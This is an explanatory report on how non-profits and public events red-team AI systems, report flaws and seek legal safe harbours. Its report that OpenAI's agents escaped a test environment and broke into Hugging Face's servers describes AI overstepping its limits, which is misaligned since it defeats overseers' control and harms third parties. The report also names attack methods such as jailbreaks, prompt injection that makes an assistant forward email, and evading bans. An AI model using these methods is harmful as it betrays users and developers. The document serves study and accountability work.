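# How civil-society groups test AI systems, report flaws and hold developers to account

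## Who tests AI from outside industry and government, and the terms they use

Civil-society testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is testing by people who neither build AI systems nor work for a government. These testers belong to non-profit laboratories, research institutes, hacker communities and campaign groups. They try to make chatbots and other AI products fail, report what they find to the developers, keep public records of failures and press for change. They cannot order a developer to fix anything, so their influence depends on the quality of their evidence and on whether companies, regulators, courts or customers act on it.

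AI companies test their own products, and governments have begun to test some of them too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI still gets less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer goods, company accounts or the food supply. They focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Civil-society groups also examine more ordinary systems, such as the software landlords use to screen tenants.

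### The vocabulary

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to learn how it does so. For example, a tester might pose as an unhappy teenager and spend an hour trying to get a chatbot to recommend a crash diet. The practice began in the military and spread to computer security, where a red team imitates a real attacker so that the defenders can find their weak points. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice has become too narrow in AI. Red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, but the paper says it now means looking for faults in a single model, with little attention to what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

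Some evidence supports the complaint. Most AI systems consist of one or more trained models wrapped in ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Yet in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw on an earlier literature review to report that none of 69 papers on red-teaming in computer security described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none described scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses.

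The other basic terms concern what testers find and what follows from it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy | A chatbot gives a starvation diet to a user who has said she is fourteen, against its developer's own rules |
| Security vulnerability | A reproducible flaw that an attacker could exploit to cause harm | Hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant forward its user's email to a stranger |
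| Behavioural flaw | A harmful pattern in what a model says or does, which needs no attacker and often has no specific fix | A hiring tool scores the same CV lower under a woman's name |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | A clinic pastes AI summaries into patients' records and nobody checks them |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation | A summary leaves out an allergy and a patient receives the wrong drug |
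| Accountability | A relation in which a developer must explain its conduct to others who can question it and impose consequences | The clinic makes its supplier explain the omission and can cancel the contract |

Definitions of these terms vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, which includes faults that involve no malice and have not yet harmed anyone. It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, except that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. A definition of "vulnerability" that requires an attacker is narrower, and this matters in practice. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a 2024 workshop that laws written for security testing need to cover bias, discrimination and toxic output explicitly to protect people who look for those problems from undue liability (Stanford HAI,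 *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

If a flaw is a breach of policy, the harder problem is deciding whose policy counts. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events, and raises the question of who gets to define problem behaviour. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), points out that regulators and institutions often understand hate speech very differently from the people who receive it, and that moderation tools built on the official understanding can silence those people.

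### Two older practices

Computer security specialists worked out how to handle faults in other people's products before AI testers needed to. In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, told a security mailing list that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, except in extenuating circumstances such as active exploitation (CERT/CC 2000). The same year a hacker using the name "rain forest puppy" circulated a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to a bug report, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. A shared public list, now known as CVE, gave each vulnerability one standard name.

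This led to coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed or stated period. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter (often the same person) tells the vendor, who makes the product. Deployers, who run the product, may also need to know, and a coordinator sometimes relays messages among them all. The arrangement assumes, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* acknowledges, that vendors provide the fixes but are not the only ones who find flaws.

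This scheme fits AI imperfectly. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who tested ordinary software before turning to machine learning, told the 2024 workshop that software testers had rules about whom to tell and when, whereas with AI he wrote a paper and posted it online. He also found it unclear whom to tell when a flaw is in a model that many other companies have built into their products. AI flaws can also be harder to fix than software vulnerabilities, which programmers often fix with a small change to the code. Researchers have spent more than a decade on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that an image classifier misclassifies them, and have made little progress toward a fix.

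Sinha and colleagues answer that security has unfixable flaws too, including the Spectre weaknesses in modern processors, and that practitioners cope by adding layers of defence around them. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at CERT, went further at the workshop, saying that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. Security methods therefore apply to many of the flaws found in AI systems. They help less with the hiring tool that marks women down, where there is no attacker and perhaps no line of code to correct.

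The closer precedent for such cases is the outside audit of algorithms. Raji and colleagues describe a loose network of journalists, academics, campaigners and specialised law firms whose investigations of advertising, hiring, criminal justice, child welfare and other fields led to lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the recall or redesign of products. In one of their examples, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, had tested face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an audit by the campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League, exposed the omission. Later measurements found that face-recognition software misidentified white men least, and that its error rate for African American and Asian people could be as much as 100 times higher.

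Auditors conventionally classify audits by who carries them out. A company examining its own product performs a first-party audit. A customer, or someone the customer hires, performs a second-party audit. An ostensibly independent body commissioned to do the audit performs a third-party audit. These categories exclude journalists and non-profits who examine a system without being commissioned. Raji and colleagues warn against trusting the labels, because a third-party audit may differ little from a first-party one when the company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. The broader term "outside assessor" covers any person or organisation, other than the developer or its owner, that tests or reviews an AI system or its developer.

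### Who does the work

Most organisations in this field are non-profits, though several are not, and their legal form indicates less about their independence than one might expect.

Specialist evaluators do the most technical work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, it is a Delaware corporation with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It also has a contract with the European AI Office, so it is not entirely independent of government. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools that other people can use to examine AI systems. It launched in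 October 2024, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile of its chief executive. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* lists developers and governments among the tools' users.

Apollo Research is the exception among the three. It tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, and until recently it operated under a charitable sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It has taken money from investors and is building products to monitor AI agents, while continuing to evaluate models for frontier developers. It has reserved board seats for directors who may put its mission ahead of other considerations. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for outside evaluations, covers conflicts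 of interest of this kind. Charities can face them too. FAR.AI, a 501(c)(3) research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for consulting to avoid subsidising private companies.

Other organisations involve the public in testing. AI Village, which Sven Cattell founded in 2018, calls itself a community of hackers and data scientists and does not state its legal form. Sponsors pay for its programmes, and three of its eleven listed leaders work at Google. Its 2021 contest for finding bias in an algorithm grew into Humane Intelligence, and the two groups helped to organise a 2023 event at the DEF CON hacker conference. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind. Two separate bodies now use the name Humane Intelligence. According to Humane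 Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*, Rumman Chowdhury stepped down as head of the non-profit in 2025 and formed a separate public benefit corporation.

Two charities keep the best-known public records of AI vulnerabilities and incidents. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) is home to the AI Vulnerability Database, according to Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, and the Responsible AI Collaborative works to advance the AI Incident Database. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the latter group's tax filings, shows no employees and no revenue for 2023.

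Think tanks and campaign groups turn findings into arguments about policy. Data & Society, a 501(c)(3) research institute, says in *Our Supporters* that it refuses funding that would compromise its independence. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit established in 1994, also does research. According to the MacArthur Foundation, it informs policymakers and courts in the United States and Europe and presses companies to change their policies and product designs. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AVERI in January 2026 to campaign for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

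These categories overlap. Blili-Hamelin is an officer of ARVA and an affiliate of Data & Society. Sean McGregor signs one paper for AVERI and another for the Responsible AI Collaborative. The pool of people is small, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the capacity for rigorous outside evaluation is concentrated in a few well-resourced organisations.

### From finding to response

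Outside testing does little good until five steps are complete. Someone must find a flaw, prove it, report it to those who can fix it, and record it where others can learn from it. Then someone with the power to act must respond. The work can stop at any step, sometimes because of someone other than the developer.

Developers control the accounts through which most outsiders reach their models. Members of ARVA warn in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* (Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues) that researchers risk suspension or a lawsuit. Earlier, New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society watchdogs. Organisations can also prevent outside testing by not disclosing the AI systems they use.

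Testers can undermine their own claims with poor proof. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so one alarming screenshot is weak evidence. People harmed by a system often lack the means to collect anything better. A developer can also make a sound result outdated by updating the product. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

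Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know the relevant channels existed. Only three accepted anonymous reports. There is little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the flaw, so a tester who reports it to only one company may leave the others exposed.

Reports of flaws in AI systems can be missing from the public record because developers rarely publish the reports they receive, and testers may never send a copy to a database. The record can also suffer if the people who maintain a database run out of money or volunteers, or classify harms in terms that don't match anyone else's.

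A developer can respond to a test result by ignoring it or using it in advertising. Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not resolve the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected images of people's faces. Regulators who might have demanded an answer often lack the staff to pursue one.

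### What outsiders add, and what they lack

Outside testing can draw on knowledge that developers lack. A company that sells policing software listens to the police who buy it, and has less reason to ask the people the police will watch. Outsiders can bring in those people, along with doctors, linguists and other experts the company has not hired. AI Village argues that no small team can find every flaw before release, and that a large crowd working together will find problems that a few experts miss. Assessors who work with several companies can also spot a weakness common to all of them.

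The other argument for outside testing is independence. Developers want to release products on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a product early. Chowdhury complained at the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders have no product launch to protect, but they do have other interests. Campaign groups gain attention from a damaging result, and evaluators need the goodwill of companies that give them access. METR's founder, Barnes, adds in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR must compete with AI companies for staff.

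Brundage and colleagues cite direct evidence that outside testing can lead to repairs. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. But both are government bodies with privileged access, so their record is better evidence for outside testing in general than for testing by a non-profit with an ordinary customer account.

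Limited access is the most serious weakness of outside testing. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, so they cannot cover a model that a company uses only internally. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), even developers that have let outsiders in have mostly kept them away from live internal systems; METR piloted the first assessment with such access in March 2026. Without that access, an outsider may know that a product failed but not why, or whether a safeguard elsewhere would have caught the failure. Skilled outside testers are also scarce. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) observes that most people able to red-team AI at scale work for the companies that make it.

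Giving outsiders more access increases the risk of leaks. They may expose trade secrets, personal data or a working method of attack, and a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under strict terms. That is a fair answer about secrets, but it helps less with a flaw that cannot be fixed. This is especially true of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies once the method of attack is public.

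## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

Most outside testers use an ordinary customer account, so they have accepted the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid the behaviour that red-teaming requires. Testers may also face legal risk under laws on hacking, copyright and illegal images, most of which predate chatbots. The best-documented penalty is the loss of an account. Lawsuits against AI testers appear to be rarer, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay for even a case that it wins. American law matters most because it governs many of the leading developers.

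### What a tester risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven AI companies. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. The paper reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most details to keep them anonymous. In the one case it describes, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account.

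A suspension can also end unrelated research that depends on the same account. Some researchers therefore choose milder attacks than a real attacker would use, or test models with downloadable weights, where there is no account to lose. These observations come from informal discussions among people who went ahead with testing, so they can't show how many others were too worried to start.

Vague terms add to the problem. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a company could read a ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to cover searching for flaws. For example, a bias test that sends a chatbot thousands of scripted questions closely resembles automatic data collection.

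It is unclear when breaking a contract also breaks an anti-hacking law. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), people can be sued or prosecuted for accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. That helps a tester who only types hostile prompts into a paid account, but the court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

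The criminal risk is lower for security work. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA, according to CyberScoop. The policy does not prevent companies from suing. It also defines research in terms of a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover bias testing, a gap Harley Geiger warned about.

### The copyright exemption that AI researchers did not get

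Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years, according to the Library of Congress's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

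In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for their own exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Security researchers already had one. The new exemption would have covered "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, advised against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she concluded the harms the researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. Her reasoning is narrow but hard to fault, because although a researcher whose account Midjourney has closed has a real grievance, an exemption would not reopen the account.

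The Copyright Office denied a proposed exemption for AI security research, although the Justice Department and some members of Congress had written in support of protecting AI research. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the request, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

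Testers did gain something from the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists methods that the office does not regard as breaches of section 1201 in themselves:

- using jailbreak prompts, or prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that a model will read;
- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting round limits on how many requests a user may send.

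A tester threatened with a section 1201 suit over one of these techniques can now cite the Copyright Office's analysis, though an exemption would have given stronger protection. The analysis doesn't cover people who break encryption to study a model for reasons other than security. It also doesn't affect contract claims, so a developer could still object to a tester's use of a second account.

For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence on ten proposed classes and 22 February 2027 for opponents' evidence. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further argument. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research, so that protection looks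 likely to continue until October 2030.

### Illegal material and confidential material

Some outputs are illegal to create or possess, whatever the tester's motive. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and US federal law has no general exception for research on it. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect testers from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testing by statute or stated policy.

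Until they do, testers need methods that avoid producing or handling the material. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched a public collection of training images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. It sent likely matches to a Canadian child-protection centre for confirmation, so its researchers did not have to view them. This method works for finding known images in a dataset, but it is much less useful for testing whether a model will generate new ones.

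Confidentiality duties differ from other legal risks because testers usually accept them by choice. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers tend to grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Signing such a contract gives a tester clear permission to test, but it may also let the developer restrict what the tester publishes and sue for breach of contract if the tester ignores those restrictions. Employees who work with outside assessors also owe their employer a duty of confidentiality.

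### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of their accounts. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 other researchers asked AI developers to make two separate promises, one not to sue good-faith testers and one not to lock them out of their accounts. They asked for both because a company that has agreed not to sue a researcher can still lock that researcher out.

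Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The developer would not make the final decision on what counted as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves in their existing policies, so researchers depended on the goodwill of the company they were criticising.

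Under the technical safe harbour, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. They would explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts suspended by mistake. They would also agree not to block research merely because the results might hurt the company.

Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways of protecting researchers' access. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers using Meta's social-media data. Or a developer could keep control of access and let an independent reviewer examine disputed suspensions afterwards. Advance approval keeps suspensions from interrupting research, but a developer might accept only a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

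### Would a safe harbour protect malicious users?

An attacker who is caught could claim to have been doing research. The proposal therefore makes protection depend on conduct. Researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, obey the law, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules, for example by using a jailbreak to commit fraud, would lose the protection, and a court could later examine what they had done.

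That answers the objection well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A developer has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off a user who keeps asking about nerve agents, and a scientist's early prompts may look the same as a poisoner's. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty. Advance approval handles this best, but it excludes unaffiliated hobbyists who find a flaw by chance.

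Brundage and colleagues would limit legal protection for professional auditors to those who follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which a careless audit does damage and nobody is held responsible.

### Who offers protection now

OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and, before it was published, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Other companies did less. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, offered comprehensive protection.

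Standard texts have since made it easier for companies to offer legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that let companies receive and often pay for reports of flaws, announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). The statement covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias and bad advice. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. Researchers who withhold findings until the company pays, or copy the system to build a competitor, may not meet the definition of good faith.

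According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes get the older statement for ordinary security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Neither version adds to the products that a programme allows people to test. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

Disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* is a free clause that any organisation can paste into its own policy. It authorises research under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws and waives conflicting terms of service. But it is written for "vulnerability research", so a company that wants to protect people looking for discriminatory output would be wise to say so. IBM's safe harbour (2025) has the same limit, defining protected research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability.

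These promises bind only the company that makes them. A chatbot on a bank's website may run on another developer's model and a third company's servers, and the bank can't waive the others' rights. GitHub, the software-hosting company, partly addresses this in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Before sharing details of a report with an affected third party, GitHub notifies the researcher and obtains that party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

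The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a broader promise. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The chapter applies only to the most capable models. The promise also appears alongside a commitment to give selected evaluators free access, so someone testing a model through an ordinary customer account may not be covered.

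| Text | Promise not to sue | Behavioural flaws | Protection for accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with appeals and reinstatement |
| HackerOne (AI statement) | Yes | Yes | Waives terms of service, but has no appeals process |
| *Safe Harbor* (disclose.io) | Yes | Doubtful | Waives terms of service, but has no appeals process |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for external evaluators | Yes, if they bear on systemic risk | Bars technical retaliation |

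### What the new state laws leave out

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers without protecting the people who test their models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states, including some that are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

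Michigan's HB 4668 would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, and it does not distinguish a criminal from a specialist working with the system owner's consent. Disclose.io expects developers to respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking. This could affect people who use AI to test other systems, such as a security specialist who asks a chatbot to interpret a scan of a client's network, or a red-teamer who uses one model to write attacks on another.

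These bills concern catastrophes. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this, but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. It calls this an inference, and concedes that AI companies were refusing offensive hacking requests before anyone drafted the bills. It would therefore be hard to tell how many refusals the laws had caused.

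Connecticut's law is the best drafted on this point. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so a test that the owner has approved is not a cyberattack. A developer may still refuse to help with the test, since the definition does not cover how developers must treat testers.

### Lawsuits, visa bans and dismissals

The best-known lawsuit involved research on a social network, but it concerned the kind of terms that AI testers also accept. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the non-profit reported on hate speech there. X alleged that the centre had broken its terms by scraping posts and had obtained other data through someone else's login. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for its speech. X appealed. The ruling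 is encouraging for testers who publish criticism, although the centre had to defend itself in court for months.

Governments can also put pressure on such groups, and a company's safe harbour cannot protect them from that. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Imran Ahmed, the centre's chief executive, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a British citizen and permanent US resident, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him.

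The third dispute concerns employees who dealt with an outside assessor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation, and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

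OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It gave no details and did not publicly link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

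The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. According to a letter the three published, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and did not remove it when she asked. In the letter, the three warn that the company may use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what auditors can see.

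Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

Whistleblower law does not necessarily protect people who test AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it, but not when they report to a non-profit evaluator. Outside testers are not covered by these provisions because they are not employees.

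### Before the first test

Before security teams attack a system, they agree on permissions and limits in a document called the rules of engagement. AI testers seem to skip this step, since none of the AI red-teaming papers in the review that Sinha and colleagues used includes it. A group without its own lawyer can still do most of the following.

1. Write a short, dated plan stating what the test is for, which products it covers and which methods the testers will use. It will be useful evidence of good faith.
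2. Save dated copies of the terms of service, usage policy, disclosure policy and any safe harbour. Check whether the safe harbour covers behavioural flaws and who decides what counts as good faith.
3. List every company whose systems the test will touch, and find out which of them have given permission.
4. Ask the developer in writing about anything doubtful, and keep the reply.
5. Use an account that no other project depends on, and decide in advance what to do if the developer suspends it.
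6. Get legal advice before bypassing encryption, a login or any other technical barrier.
7. Rule out prompts that could produce illegal images. Leave that work to organisations with legal authority to do it.
8. Agree what happens if someone else's personal data appears. Under the 2024 proposal, testers would stop, report it at once and delete their copies.
9. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, check what the group may publish and whom it may tell. Ask any employee who supplies material to get the employer's permission in writing.
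10. Find a lawyer who will take a call at short notice, and ask staff who are not citizens whether publication could affect their visas.

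## Running a public red-teaming exercise

In a public red-teaming exercise, people from outside the developer, many with no training in AI, follow agreed rules as they try to make a system misbehave. The exercise can reduce participants' legal risk, because a developer that supplies a model for it has agreed to the testing. The organisers then have to separate real flaws from bad outputs that a prompt produced by chance, and get somebody to act on the real flaws.

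### Five exercises from 2023 and 2024

AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI (which organises community AI events) ran the first of these exercises at DEF CON in August 2023. Singh and colleagues attended as observers, although ARVA, one of the two organisations behind their study, was also a partner in the event. A second exercise followed at DEF CON a year later. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe it from the judges' side in *To Err is AI*. Many of them worked for the Allen Institute for AI, whose model was the target.

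Humane Intelligence ran the other three with government bodies in late 2024. One was an online pilot for ARIA, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Another took place alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in computer security. The third was a joint exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The organisers describe all three in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so the exercises' designs are now more useful than their scores.

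| Exercise | Participants | Target | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Conference visitors, including community-college students | Language models from eight developers | Produce any of 21 listed kinds of failure, for points | Open dataset and a transparency report |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 people | OLMo, an open language model, and its safety filter | Show that the system contradicts its documentation | 200 reports; $7,400 in bounties |
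| ARIA pilot | 457 enrolled; any adult US resident could apply | Three language models | Three fixed scenarios, for points | A ranked pool of testers for CAMLIS |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Testers chosen from the 30 best ARIA scorers | Products from four owners | Produce failures in six categories of risk | A reported 139 ways round safeguards; no official report |
| Singapore | People from nine countries, in person and online | Language models | Elicit cultural bias in nine languages | Data for building new tests |

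### Choosing the question

Whoever designs a red-teaming exercise decides which failures testers look for. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* repeats a common complaint that companies' own red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. In the ARIA pilot, the government programme defined the scenarios. Testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

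Judges can agree on whether an AI system has revealed a spoiler, though spoilers do little harm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) call a risk "consentive" when people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, as with leaks of private data, and "dissentive" when they disagree, as with hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think researchers have spent too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts.

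A public exercise, with hundreds of people from different backgrounds, is most useful for questions whose answers depend on who is judging. A few specialists can answer other questions, such as whether a model leaks private data.

Communities can also decide for themselves what to test. In February 2024 SeedAI and a local group, Black Tech Street, held an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, that combined red-teaming with practical uses of AI in Black life. Participants used a chatbot to plan a business launch, for example. One asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. A developer's list of harms would probably not have included that failure.

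The organisers should also write down in advance what would count as an answer. Feffer and colleagues provide a bank of questions for this, including which version of the model is under test, why the organisers chose this risk over others, and how much failure they would accept. If organisers decide how much failure is acceptable only after seeing the results, they can call almost any result a success.

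### Recruiting participants

Singh and colleagues found that practitioners valued technical knowledge of AI, professional knowledge of a field such as medicine, and cultural knowledge from lived experience. They disagreed about how much weight each deserved. One adviser on AI governance complained that some companies' testers were "literally people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should believe their results. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician who also works on machine learning, pointed out that good marks on medical licensing questions do not reflect the practice of medicine, and argued that people who practise it know where a model is likely to fail.

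Members of the public can test knowledge that a professional team would not think to check. At DEF CON 2023, a community-college student asked a model about her small home town in India, and the model gave only a general reply.

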